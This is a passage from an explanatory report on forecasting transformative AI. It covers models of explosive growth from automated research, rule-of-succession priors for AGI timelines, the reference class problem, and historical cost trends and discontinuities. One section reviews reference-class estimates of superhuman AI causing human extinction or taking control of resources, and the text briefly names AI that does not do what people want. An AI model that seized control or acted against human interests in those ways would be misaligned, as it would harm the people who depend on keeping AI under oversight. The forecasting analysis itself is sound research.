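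Past growth rates provide an estimate of *λ*/*β*, but the estimate depends on what one counts as research. Kremer assumed that technology grew by 2% a year and population by 1%, which led him to a *λ* of 1.2 and a *β* of 0.6. The ratio is 2, well above the threshold for runaway growth. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who put the ratio at about 0.32 for the American economy. The estimates probably differ mainly because Kremer counted everyone as a potential inventor, while Bloom's team measured research effort, which has grown much faster than population. At 0.32, AI researchers on a fixed stock of computers would make slower and slower progress. But this loop depends on the ratio for AI software, which could be quite different from the ratio for the whole economy.

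### Rising growth rates that never reach infinity

In equations of this form, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this result depends on the choice of equation. If dA/dt = A × log A, for instance, the growth rate rises forever but *A* is finite at every date.

He also has a more practical objection. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can help. If each round of this takes at least a month, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so *A* cannot become infinite, however large the gains are. For *A* to become infinite in a finite time, the rounds must shrink fast enough that infinitely many fit into that time. Rounds of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on would do this because they add up to two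 years, but rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on would not, because their total grows without limit. If the rounds shrink fast enough, even a small fixed gain from each is sufficient.

Ord doubts that the time each round takes can shrink towards zero. An AI system might rewrite its own supporting software in seconds, but better training methods take months and new chip-making technology can take decades. He thinks growth could accelerate while people and machines find ways to shorten the rounds, then continue at a fast but constant percentage rate, and finally level off. If an AI measure grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, that would therefore not prove it was heading for infinity. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, the consequences could be serious, because each year would bring a decade of progress.

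In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) questions another part of the equation, the assumption that *λ* is constant, which implies that enough researchers could make progress at any speed. He argues that at any time only so many researchers can usefully work at once, and that better tools for dividing and coordinating the work raise that limit. For example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try one change before they can plan the next.

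If those tools improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than technology as a whole, growth runs away but takes longer. If they lag further behind, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising. We cannot tell from past growth in AI efficiency which of these will happen, because a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem and measuring when extra agents stop helping.

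### From faster research to explosive growth

Faster progress in AI software would not necessarily make the world economy grow by 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu assessed three arguments that it would, once AI could do nearly all human work, and nine arguments against.

Their main argument in favour adds the production of goods to the research loop. If the economy doubles its machines, its AI workers and all its other physical inputs, it can produce at least twice as much by doing everything twice. It also has twice the research effort, which at Bloom's ratio of 0.32 eventually raises technology by another 25%. Output therefore rises 2.5-fold, enough to more than double inputs again, and growth accelerates. This works even if some inputs, such as land, cannot grow, as long as doubling the rest raises output by at least 60% before counting any new technology. So a ratio too low for runaway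 progress on fixed hardware can be high enough when the economy also builds more hardware.

The second argument doesn't depend on new technology. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that a digital worker would cost about $15,000, based on estimates of how much computation a human brain does. At that price, a society that invested 20% of its income could expand its workforce fast enough for explosive growth. If a brain does ten times as much computation, which they also considered possible, the cost would be $150,000, and society would have to invest its entire income. Computing has been getting cheaper, so this obstacle might not last, but robots would add to the cost.

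Their third argument concerns a single large rise in output. It also gives a way to measure the objection from *bottlenecks*, which is that the tasks AI cannot do will hold back everything else. Let *f* be the share of tasks that still need people, and let *σ* measure how easily plenty of one task's output can make up for a shortage of another's. If AI does unlimited amounts of the other tasks and people move to those that remain, output grows by a factor of

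(1/*f*)^(1/(1 − *σ*))

| Tasks that still need people | *σ* = 0 | *σ* = ⅓ | *σ* = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 10% | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| 5% | 20 | 89 | 400 |

When *σ* is 0, the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, and bottlenecks are at their worst. Studies of how easily machines replace workers in the United States put *σ* between 0.45 and 0.87, so Erdil and Besiroglu regard ⅓ as pessimistic. Bottlenecks limit how far output can rise, but whether growth is explosive also depends on how long the rise takes. An eightfold increase means growth of about 30% a year if it takes eight years, but just over 5% if it takes forty. The assumption of unlimited AI labour is also generous, since Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the computers in the world in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers.

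Erdil and Besiroglu thought each of the nine objections was unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They took five of them more seriously: regulation, shortages of inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, AI that does not reliably do what people want, and official statistics that miss the growth. They gave less weight to research becoming harder than expected, people's preference for human-made goods, physical limits, and the failure of earlier inventions to speed up growth. On regulation, they pointed out that England banned the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, and that smugglers defeated the ban between the 1780s and 1840s.

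If nine obstacles each had an independent 10% chance of stopping explosive growth, there would be a 61% chance that at least one did. The real figure would be lower because the obstacles share causes. For example, AI that was very good at solving problems would help with most of them. Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that explosive growth this century was about as likely as not if AI could do nearly all work. They report that Davidson tentatively put the chance at 30% for sufficiently advanced AI.

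Economists surveyed about growth to 2100 did not expect anything like this. According to Davidson, every one of them was at least 90% confident that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average. The survey gave them growth rates for the twentieth century only and had no questions about AI or outcomes with less than a 10% chance.

### Looking for early signs

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017), the economist William Nordhaus looked for evidence in the economy and argued that cheap computing can transform growth only if information can easily replace inputs such as labour, energy and materials. The cost of a computation had fallen by 53% a year since 1940, but people still needed food and houses. If information is a poor substitute for these, people will spend a smaller share of their income on it as it gets cheaper, and further improvements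 will eventually add little to growth.

Nordhaus tested this with 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929. Goods whose prices fell fastest tended to lose share of spending, which suggests that they substitute poorly for other goods. He also proposed signs on the production side. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the paper, lists two of them. Productivity growth should be speeding up, and capital owners' share of income should be approaching 100%. The post notes that productivity growth was slowing down. Futurism, a technology news site, reported that the evidence met two of the seven conditions in his first draft. Nordhaus concluded that rapid acceleration was not near, which the forum post takes to mean not before 2100.

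Nordhaus's tests are good evidence that computers had not set off an acceleration by the mid-2010s. They are weaker evidence about the rest of the century, because they measure how well information technology replaced other inputs when it could do few human jobs. On Davidson's account, growth should stay steady until machines can replace people in most work, so both men would have expected Nordhaus's results. Nordhaus thought that productivity would probably accelerate greatly if computers could do everything people can.

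Economists still disagree, even with recent models. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several linked research sectors. Progress in software speeds up research on hardware and in other sectors, and higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, with software research fully automated and 5% of research tasks automated in other sectors, the model reached infinity within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this if automation spread fast enough. Ord's point about the length of each round is a reason to doubt the infinity, but not necessarily to doubt several years of very rapid growth beforehand.

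In their review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek find that machines that can make more machines would raise growth dramatically in nearly every model, whereas automating research alone might not. Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, applies the bottleneck argument to research. In his model, the effect of AI on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how much the remaining tasks slow the work. Drug research that has to wait for clinical trials would therefore gain less than software design.

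Agrawal, McHale and Oettl say economists are far from agreeing on how AI will affect growth. In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) traces the split between two leading views to different assumptions about how people produce knowledge, including whether AI plays any part in it.

### Which parameters would survive the change

Robert Lucas's test for economic models applies to each number in these equations. A forecaster can safely use an old estimate only if AI would not change the quantity being estimated.

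Nonrivalry carries over to AI systems, because they can share an idea at least as freely as people can. The difficulty of finding new ideas, *β*, has a fair chance of carrying over too, because it depends mostly on the problems and not on who is working on them. However, past discoveries may not show how hard the next ones will be.

The case for *λ* is much weaker, since *λ* describes how human researchers work together. Copies of one AI model can share code and results without years of training, which should raise *λ*. But they tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

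Substitution between machines and workers, *σ*, fails the test most clearly. Nordhaus used past substitution to argue that acceleration was far off, and Erdil and Besiroglu used it to argue that bottlenecks would be mild. Their evidence came from machines that could not do most jobs, but the forecasts depend on what happens when machines can.

If *λ* is 0.8, raising *β* from only 0.75 to 0.85 changes the forecast from runaway growth to a gradual slowdown, and the published estimates are nowhere near accurate enough to tell these values apart. Erdil and Besiroglu also relied on a count of past cases when they asked whether a scarce input, such as land, energy or capital, would hold growth back. Growth had become about thirty times faster since the farming era, and one new bottleneck, the limit on population growth, had appeared in that time. From this single case they calculated a 40% chance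 that another would appear before growth became ten times faster again. Their final estimate was substantially lower because existing studies suggest that doubling labour and capital raises output by much more than the 60% their main argument requires, and because a fast-growing digital workforce could produce explosive growth for a while even if a bottleneck did appear.

Even with perfect estimates, the equations would forecast only what happens after AI takes over most research and production. Since the late nineteenth century, the same mechanism has implied that growth will hold steady or slow until something replaces the missing people. Neither Kremer's islands nor the history of world output shows when that will happen, so the date has to be estimated from other evidence.

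## Base rates for something that has never happened

Researchers have been trying to build machines as intelligent as people since at least 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI. Their past success rate is zero, so it can't be used to estimate when they will succeed. The same method would predict that nobody ever does anything for the first time.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace studied the opposite case, an event that has happened every time. Suppose someone knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen every day so far. Dividing the number of sunrises by the number of days gives a 100% chance that it will rise tomorrow, even if that person has seen only three sunrises. Laplace's solution, the *rule of succession*, also works for things that have never happened.

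### The rule of succession

Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that all values of this chance from 0 to 1 are equally plausible at the start. The unknown chance is like a mark placed at random on a ruler that runs from 0 to 1. Each year is a trial in which a pin lands at a random point on the ruler, and the trial is a success if the pin lands to the left of the mark.

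After *n* years of failure, all *n* pins lie to the right of the mark. The pins and the mark divide the ruler into *n* + 2 gaps. Since all these points fell at random, the next pin is equally likely to land in any of the gaps, as far as anyone can tell without measuring them. Only the leftmost gap counts as a success, so

chance of success next year = 1 / (*n* + 2)

Before the first trial, Laplace's rule gives a one-half chance of success. A forecaster who expects a harder task can start with some imaginary failures. If there are *m* of these, including the one that Laplace's rule already contains, the chance of success in the first year is 1 / (1 + *m*). After *n* real failures, the chance in the next year is 1 / (1 + *m* + *n*).

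The chance of failing for another *k* years is the product of the yearly chances of failure:

(*m* + *n*)/(*m* + *n* + 1) × (*m* + *n* + 1)/(*m* + *n* + 2) × ... × (*m* + *n* + *k* − 1)/(*m* + *n* + *k*)

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (*m* + *n*)/(*m* + *n* + *k*). Therefore

chance of success within *k* years = *k* / (*m* + *n* + *k*)

If *n* is 0 and *k* equals *m*, the probability is one half. So choosing *m* means estimating how many years of trying would give an even chance of success, as judged before anyone starts.

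*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) used this approach to forecast *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which it defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. By 2020, researchers had tried for 64 years without success, and 16 years remained until the end of 2036. Laplace's *m* of 1 gives 16/81, or about 20%. An *m* of 299, meaning a first-year chance of 1 in 300, gives 16/379, or about 4%. The table repeats the calculation from 2026, assuming that nobody has yet built AGI.

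| First-year chance | *m* | From 2020: by 2036 | From 2026: by 2036 | From 2026: by 2042 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 19.8% | 12.3% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 8.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 299 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.5% |

Every row uses the same record of failure, so the differences between rows come entirely from the starting assumption. The extra six years of failure barely change a sixteen-year forecast unless *m* is small.

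The formula gives little support to the argument, sometimes made, that AGI must be unlikely soon because researchers have failed for so long. Seventy years of failure lower a yearly chance of 1 in 300 only to 1 in 370. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2036 must have another reason for doubt, such as a belief that AGI already looked about a thousand years away in 1956.

### Choosing a first-year chance

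Laplace's own assumption is far too optimistic for a large research project. It implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the unit of time, falling to 83% with two-year trials and rising to 99% with monthly ones. Davidson avoided this problem by choosing *m* to match a reasonable chance of success over a longer period, such as a century. He calls the result a *semi-informative prior* because it uses some background knowledge but no details about AI research. He drew that knowledge from four reference classes.

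| Reference class | First-year chance |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1 in 3,000; cautious estimate 1 in 300, optimistic estimate 1 in 50 |
| Transformative technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100, or on a stricter view 1 in 300 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 |
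| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 |

In "Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines", Tom Davidson considered ambitious technologies the most relevant reference class. He listed 11 that succeeded, after a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out fields that failed. To allow for those failures, he cautiously put a field's chance of success in its first year at 1 in 300, which implies a 25% chance in its first century.

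Davidson used the technologies under development in 2020 to check for absurd forecasts. He counted about ten of them and put the expected number to arrive within a decade at less than 0.5, so he could not give each a high yearly chance of arriving. The mathematical conjectures had the best data, but he doubted that proving one was much like building AGI.

Davidson considered all these arguments weak. He favoured a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and used 1 in 300 as his central figure.

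The starting date matters much less when years are weighted by technological progress. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BCE and every year counts equally, nearly 7,000 years of failure reduce the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%. But technology advanced very slowly for most of that time. When Davidson weighted each year by measures such as economic growth, the whole period before 1956 counted for only 140 to 220 modern years. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, including that period lowered the forecast from about 4% to about 3%.

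### Counting effort instead of years

Counting calendar years gives 1960, when there were few AI researchers, the same weight as 2020, when there were many thousands. Davidson therefore defined a trial in two other ways. One was a 1% increase in all the AI research ever done, measured in researcher-years. The other was a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone had used to develop a single AI system. He used percentages because ideas usually get harder to find. When they do, each 1% increase in total research in the standard research equation raises the level of technology by about the same percentage as the one before.

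To make the results comparable, he assumed that the calendar-year forecast suited a field whose research effort grew by 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. AI research had been growing by about 11% a year, so it got through trials about two and a half times as fast. The 64 years of failure were therefore equivalent to 159 typical years, and the 16 years left until 2036 to 40. The formula then gives 40 / (299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, twice the calendar-year figure.

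Counting computing power raised the central estimate to about 15%, because computing was getting cheaper and developers were spending more on it. This estimate required a forecast of future spending, and Davidson gave roughly equal weight to a cost of $100 million and a cost of $100 billion for the largest training run by 2036.

He then combined the three definitions, giving each an initial weight of 30% and leaving 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He reduced the weight of any version that had given AGI a high probability of arriving by 2020. His central estimates were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs that he found plausible gave 1% to 18% for 2036 and 5% to 35% for 2100.

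A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to Davidson's report, called the method useless because AGI has no clear "first trial" whose chance of success anyone could sensibly estimate. Davidson replied to similar criticism that the trials need not be taken literally. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 may be wrong, but it is still meaningful because it can be read as a belief that AGI was as likely to take more than 299 years as less.

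He accepted a related criticism, that the model makes success most likely in the first year, which is unrealistic for something that takes many steps. When he modelled several steps and kept the chance of success in the first century the same, the chance of success in the early years was much lower. After a few decades, though, the two models' yearly chances differed by less than a factor of two.

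Another starting assumption is based on counting people instead of effort. According to a comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post introducing Davidson's work, someone who wonders when AI will arrive should treat themselves as a random pick from everyone who ever wonders this. If the number of such people grows exponentially, half of them live during the last doubling before AI arrives, so it is probably close.

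Suppose the number of such people doubles every five years from 1956 until AGI arrives in 2036. Half of all those who use this argument to expect AGI within five years will be right, but they will all live in the last of the sixteen five-year periods, and everyone who uses it earlier will be wrong.

### What the method leaves out

Davidson compared his method to the reasoning of someone who went into isolation in 1956. Each year this person learns how much research and computing went into AI and whether AGI exists, but nothing about what AI systems can do. The method therefore excludes AI systems' abilities, their rate of improvement, expert opinion and any estimate of how far away AGI is. Davidson intended the result as a starting point that people would then adjust for this evidence.

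In 2021 the missing evidence mostly counted against AGI arriving soon. AI systems were not close to running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research, and Davidson doubted they would be able to do so within a few years. When he assumed AGI would not arrive by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%. AI systems have since taken on parts of scientific research, but the isolated forecaster would not know this.

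Suppose that the progress since 2020 was ten times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it is not. Updating a forecast on that evidence means converting its probability to odds and multiplying the odds by ten. The forecast of 2.6% in the table would rise to 21%, and Laplace's 12.3% to 58%. The factor of ten is invented, and people who disagree about AGI would choose very different numbers. But almost any serious view of recent progress will change the forecast more than another few years without AGI would.

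### One event, several classes

Davidson's four classes led to different answers, an example of what philosophers call the *reference class problem*. The Victorian logician John Venn illustrated it with an imaginary case. Suppose living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both rates could be correct, but they imply opposite answers about whether an Englishman with tuberculosis should live there.

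Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. In Venn's example, that class would be English people with tuberculosis who had moved to Madeira, if there were enough of them. The narrowest class for an unprecedented event contains only the event itself, so a forecaster has to choose among many wider classes.

Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that every major theory of probability faces some version of the reference class problem, including theories that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. He concluded that probabilities are fundamentally conditional. A forecaster can ask how likely an outcome is given that AI is a new technology, or given that it is a new kind of intelligent being, but the outcome may have no single probability independent of such conditions.

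In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected data for many such classes. The next table combines some of his figures with Davidson's to estimate the probability that machines which outperform people at almost everything will transform the world within fifty years.

| Class | What the count covers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| New technologies | Inventions that could have transformed the world, and the share that did | About 18% |
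| New species | Living great ape species, of which only humans came to dominate other animals | 1 in 8, or 12.5% |
| Industrial revolutions | Two past transformations, with more weight on years of faster technological progress | About 1 in 130 a year, or 32% in fifty years |
| Failed predictions of upheaval | Predictions that did not come true | 0% by definition |

The classes can also be drawn differently. Counting every primate species as newly intelligent lowers the rate for species from 1 in 8 to 1 in 450. Without weighting for technological progress, two transformations in 10,000 years give a chance of only about 1% in fifty years. The rates also measure slightly different things, since the rate for industrial revolutions concerns whether a transformation will begin, while the rates for technologies and species concern what happens after something new appears.

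The last class is not a valid reference class, because nobody can know that a prediction belongs in it until the prediction has failed. A fair count would cover all predictions of upheaval, including those that came true. The closest figures in Freitas-Groff's survey count past inventions that people at the time could reasonably have feared would end humanity. There were about 80 by one of his definitions and about 7 by another, and none caused extinction.

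One estimate avoids a rate of zero by starting the count with half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary survival. This gives a 0.6% chance of extinction per invention if the record contains 80 inventions, and 6.3% if it contains 7. Laplace's rule, which starts with one of each, would roughly double both figures. The clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Even if each of the seven inventions had carried a 35% chance of extinction, humanity would have had about a one in twenty chance of surviving them all, and only if it survived could anyone look back at the record.

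### Classes for AI catastrophe

Freitas-Groff mainly asked how likely superhuman AI is to cause human extinction and what share of the resources now available to people it might come to control. His average estimates of the chance of extinction over fifty years vary greatly between reference classes.

| Class | Average | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a newly capable species | 6.7% | 0% and 67% |
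| Past inventions that could have seemed threatening | 3.9% | 0.6% and 6.3% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | 2.3% | Almost 0% and 59% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0% and 0.1% |
| Other extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0.005% | 0% and 0.06% |

He gave the most weight to new species, because people often compare humans facing a superhuman AI to gorillas facing humans. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out soon after humans arrived. Dividing that share by eight to allow for the other great apes, which caused no known extinctions, gives 6%. Dividing it by 450 to allow for all primates gives 0.1%. He also looked at mammals that people had introduced to islands, where each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points. The data are reasonably good in each case,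 so most of the disagreement is about which animals resemble a superhuman AI.

The reference class of other threats, such as asteroids, gives much lower rates. Freitas-Groff thought these probably understated the danger from a machine that pursues goals, because asteroids have no intent to harm. He also had little confidence in rates based on existing AI systems, because very few recorded incidents had killed anyone, and no standard statistical curve fitted the data well enough to support a forecast of billions of deaths.

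The method of averaging matters almost as much as the choice of class. His ordinary weighted average across classes gives a 3.75% chance of extinction in fifty years. A geometric average, which multiplies values instead of adding them, gives 0.03%, more than a hundred times lower. For example, the ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, because the higher figure dominates, but their geometric average is 0.1%.

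The corresponding averages for the share of resources that AI would control are much closer together, at 16% and 26%. One reason is that something can take over a large share of resources without killing everyone. Governments and companies, for example, control a large part of the world's wealth.

Critics call this kind of argument "reference class tennis" because each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own. Freitas-Groff replied that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows which ones a forecaster must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. In his survey, the highest estimates come from humans' record with other animals and from broad definitions of a serious product defect. Someone who thinks extinction is more likely than not must rely heavily on these classes or on evidence from outside the survey.

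### What people mean by an "outside view"

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI, once encouraged people to use the outside view far more. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, recommended dropping the term altogether. He had noticed people using it for at least eight different things:

- counting outcomes in a reference class
- extending a trend
- averaging several methods
- correcting for a suspected bias
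- deferring to the opinion of a large group
- distrusting ideas that sound like science fiction
- having a low starting probability, whatever its origin
- relying on the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines, which other people called an inside view

Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of uses of the phrase "outside view" involved a reference class. This matters because the evidence for the outside view comes mainly from reference classes with many similar cases, like the textbook projects in Kahneman's story. Someone who says that AGI is unlikely "on the outside view" may only mean that it sounds strange, but the phrase makes that impression sound like the result of an established method. Kokotajlo also objected to an argument that forecasters have to use the outside view because nobody has seen AGI arrive. He thought this was backwards, since the method works best with many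 past cases.

He treated Davidson's use of reference classes as a proper example of the method but asked people to call looser comparisons analogies. By that standard, several of Freitas-Groff's classes are probably analogies, since a superhuman AI is not much like a car with faulty brakes.

A reviewer of the post agreed that people should be more precise but thought a ban went too far, because misuse doesn't justify giving up a useful distinction. Another reader used "outside" for reasoning from patterns and "inside" for reasoning from mechanisms, without assuming that either was more reliable. This usage is sensible, but it leaves out the claim that an outside view deserves more trust.

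### Whether any class is suitable

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject every reference class proposed for human extinction caused by AI. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has defended the use of reference classes even for events as surprising as the collapse of the Soviet Union. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such events are still far less unusual than extinction from AI. Other empires have broken up, but no species has died out because of a machine it built. In their view, we cannot use the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents to predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

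The hundredfold gap between Freitas-Groff's two averages supports this criticism. A government could not sensibly decide how strict a law should be using a number that changes so much with the method of averaging. The criticism is more specific than the general argument from novelty, because it concerns one outcome and the reference classes people have used to estimate it. It is weaker against forecasts of large economic change, which has happened before, or of sudden progress in a technology, for which there are many more cases.

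Rejecting the estimates doesn't show that the risk is small. If nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, nobody can be confident that restricting AI would do more harm than good. Freitas-Groff's survey can be useful to a government even if its averages are unreliable, because anyone who is nearly certain of survival or extinction has to explain why the reference classes that suggest otherwise don't apply.

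Counting works better for disasters that have happened several times. Jacob Steinhardt, in *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, found 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. This gives a rate of about 2% a year, or a 64% chance of at least one in fifty years. For events that killed at least 10%, the rate falls to 0.2% a year, or about one event in the whole period. No event has killed everyone, so a forecaster has to choose a starting assumption to estimate the rate of human extinction, as with AGI.

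## What the records of other technologies show

Catastrophes and accelerations of the world economy are rare, but dozens of technologies have usable records of cost or performance. Each was once new, so their records are a test of whether novelty alone makes forecasting impossible.

### Steady falls in cost

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer. Each record covered between 10 and 39 years. They back-tested six formulas, and two were among the best:

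- *Moore's law*, in its general form, has cost falling by a fixed percentage every year.
- *Wright's law*, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, has cost falling by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles.

Wright's law was slightly more accurate than Moore's law. A formula by William Nordhaus combined the two. It fitted past costs well, but its forecasts were so poor that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

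The two laws performed alike because production usually grew exponentially. Suppose total production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. The cost then falls by about 7% a year, and both laws describe the decline equally well. Their forecasts would differ only if the growth rate of production changed. Yudkowsky's objection to extending Moore's law, that rival explanations fit the same record, therefore applies to many other technologies.

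Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied how wrong such forecasts tend to be. They took 53 technologies that had clearly become cheaper and forecast each one's cost by extending its average yearly change over the previous five years. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, to compare with what happened. In the simplest version of their model,

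expected squared error = *K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

Here *K* is the typical size of a year's random change in cost, on a logarithmic scale, *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term in the brackets comes from random changes, which accumulate. The second comes from misjudging the trend, since an error in the estimated yearly rate recurs in every future year. The table shows the typical error as a multiple of *K*.

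| Years ahead | Trend estimated from 5 yearly changes | Trend estimated from 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 5.7 |

The squared errors were about twice what the simple model predicted, because years of unusually fast or slow progress tended to come in runs. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the model matched the errors well at almost every horizon.

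They then applied it to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. The price had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, with a *K* of 0.15. Extending the trend by 17 years gives

0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) = $0.15 per watt in 2030

With 33 yearly changes as data and the allowance for runs, the model's 95% range for the price in 2030 is about 2 cents to about $1.18. The model gives only a 5% chance that the price will be no lower than in 2013. So a forecaster could be confident that the price would fall, but the top of the range is about sixty times the bottom.

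Faster progress also tends to be less regular. The cost of American milk fell by about 2% a year. The cost of sequencing DNA fell by more than half each year, and its random changes were about forty times as large as milk's. A technology improving as fast as AI could therefore stay on its trend and still surprise people by a wide margin.

These tests weaken the objection that innovation is unpredictable because it is new. Nobody in 1980 could have listed the improvements that would make solar panels cheaper, but their combined effect was fairly regular. The data contained several structural breaks, but Farmer and Lafond found that these were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

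But the 53 technologies were chosen with hindsight from an initial 66. The 13 removed, including crude oil and nuclear power, had not clearly become cheaper over the whole record. American nuclear plants became two or three times as expensive, and for decades experts underestimated their costs by a factor of about three. A forecaster in 1970 would not have known to leave nuclear power out. Also, none of the records covers a period in which machines took over most of the research, so the tests cannot show whether a trend would continue through such a change.

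### Sudden jumps

A method that works for most technologies can still miss a rare leap, and a single leap might matter more than decades of steady progress. The research group AI Impacts spent several years looking for such discontinuities. It gathered about 90 suggestions from its researchers, from social media and from readers, whom it offered a bounty. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers the 38 trends for which the group found suitable data.

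AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example of how to measure a discontinuity. Suppose the record five years ago was 600 units and had been rising by 2 units a year, and someone now reaches 800. At the old rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years, but it took five, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. The researchers called a jump "robust" if they judged that the earlier trend had been clear enough for the jump to stand out.

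They found 88 jumps of more than ten years, including 39 of more than a hundred. Only 14 of those 39 were robust, and ten events accounted for all 14. The table lists seven of these events.

| Year | Event | What jumped | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1858 | The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
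| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German long-range gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | A new ceramic superconductor | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

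Chemical explosives took about a thousand years to improve from half the power of TNT to twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) links this jump to a new source of energy, a sudden rise in research spending and the minimum amount of material needed for a chain reaction. But AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons made explosive power cheaper, so a jump in one measure may not bring a jump in a closely related one.

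The size of a jump also depends on the expected curve. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the growth of the Royal Navy's largest warships had been closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Compared with that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Ship sizes then stopped following the hyperbola, as population stopped following von Foerster's, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

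Some jumps in one quantity could have been predicted from smooth progress in another. Before 1919, aeroplanes had become much faster than ships but could not carry enough fuel to cross the Atlantic. When they could, the record speed for a crossing rose about fourfold at once. Intercontinental missiles are a clearer case, because a ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight and can only reach a distant target if it starts out extremely fast. Grace points out that someone who watched rockets improve could have worked out that the first one to cross an ocean would be much faster than any aircraft.

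Knowledge of causes helped less with superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough. Physicists thought their leading theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (−243°C), but in 1987 researchers found a ceramic that superconducts at more than 90 kelvin.

A search for jumps can also miss important changes. After the invention of printing, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43, but AI Impacts found no robust jump in the number or price of books. It also found no jump of more than ten years in chess programs' ratings or in American deaths from syphilis after the introduction of penicillin. The *Great Eastern*, by contrast, was a huge jump in ship size but had little commercial success, and its owners never filled its holds.

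Jumps and lasting changes of pace seem to be related. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress had changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a sudden advance is a reason to expect further rapid progress rather than a return to the old rate.

### From selected cases to a base rate

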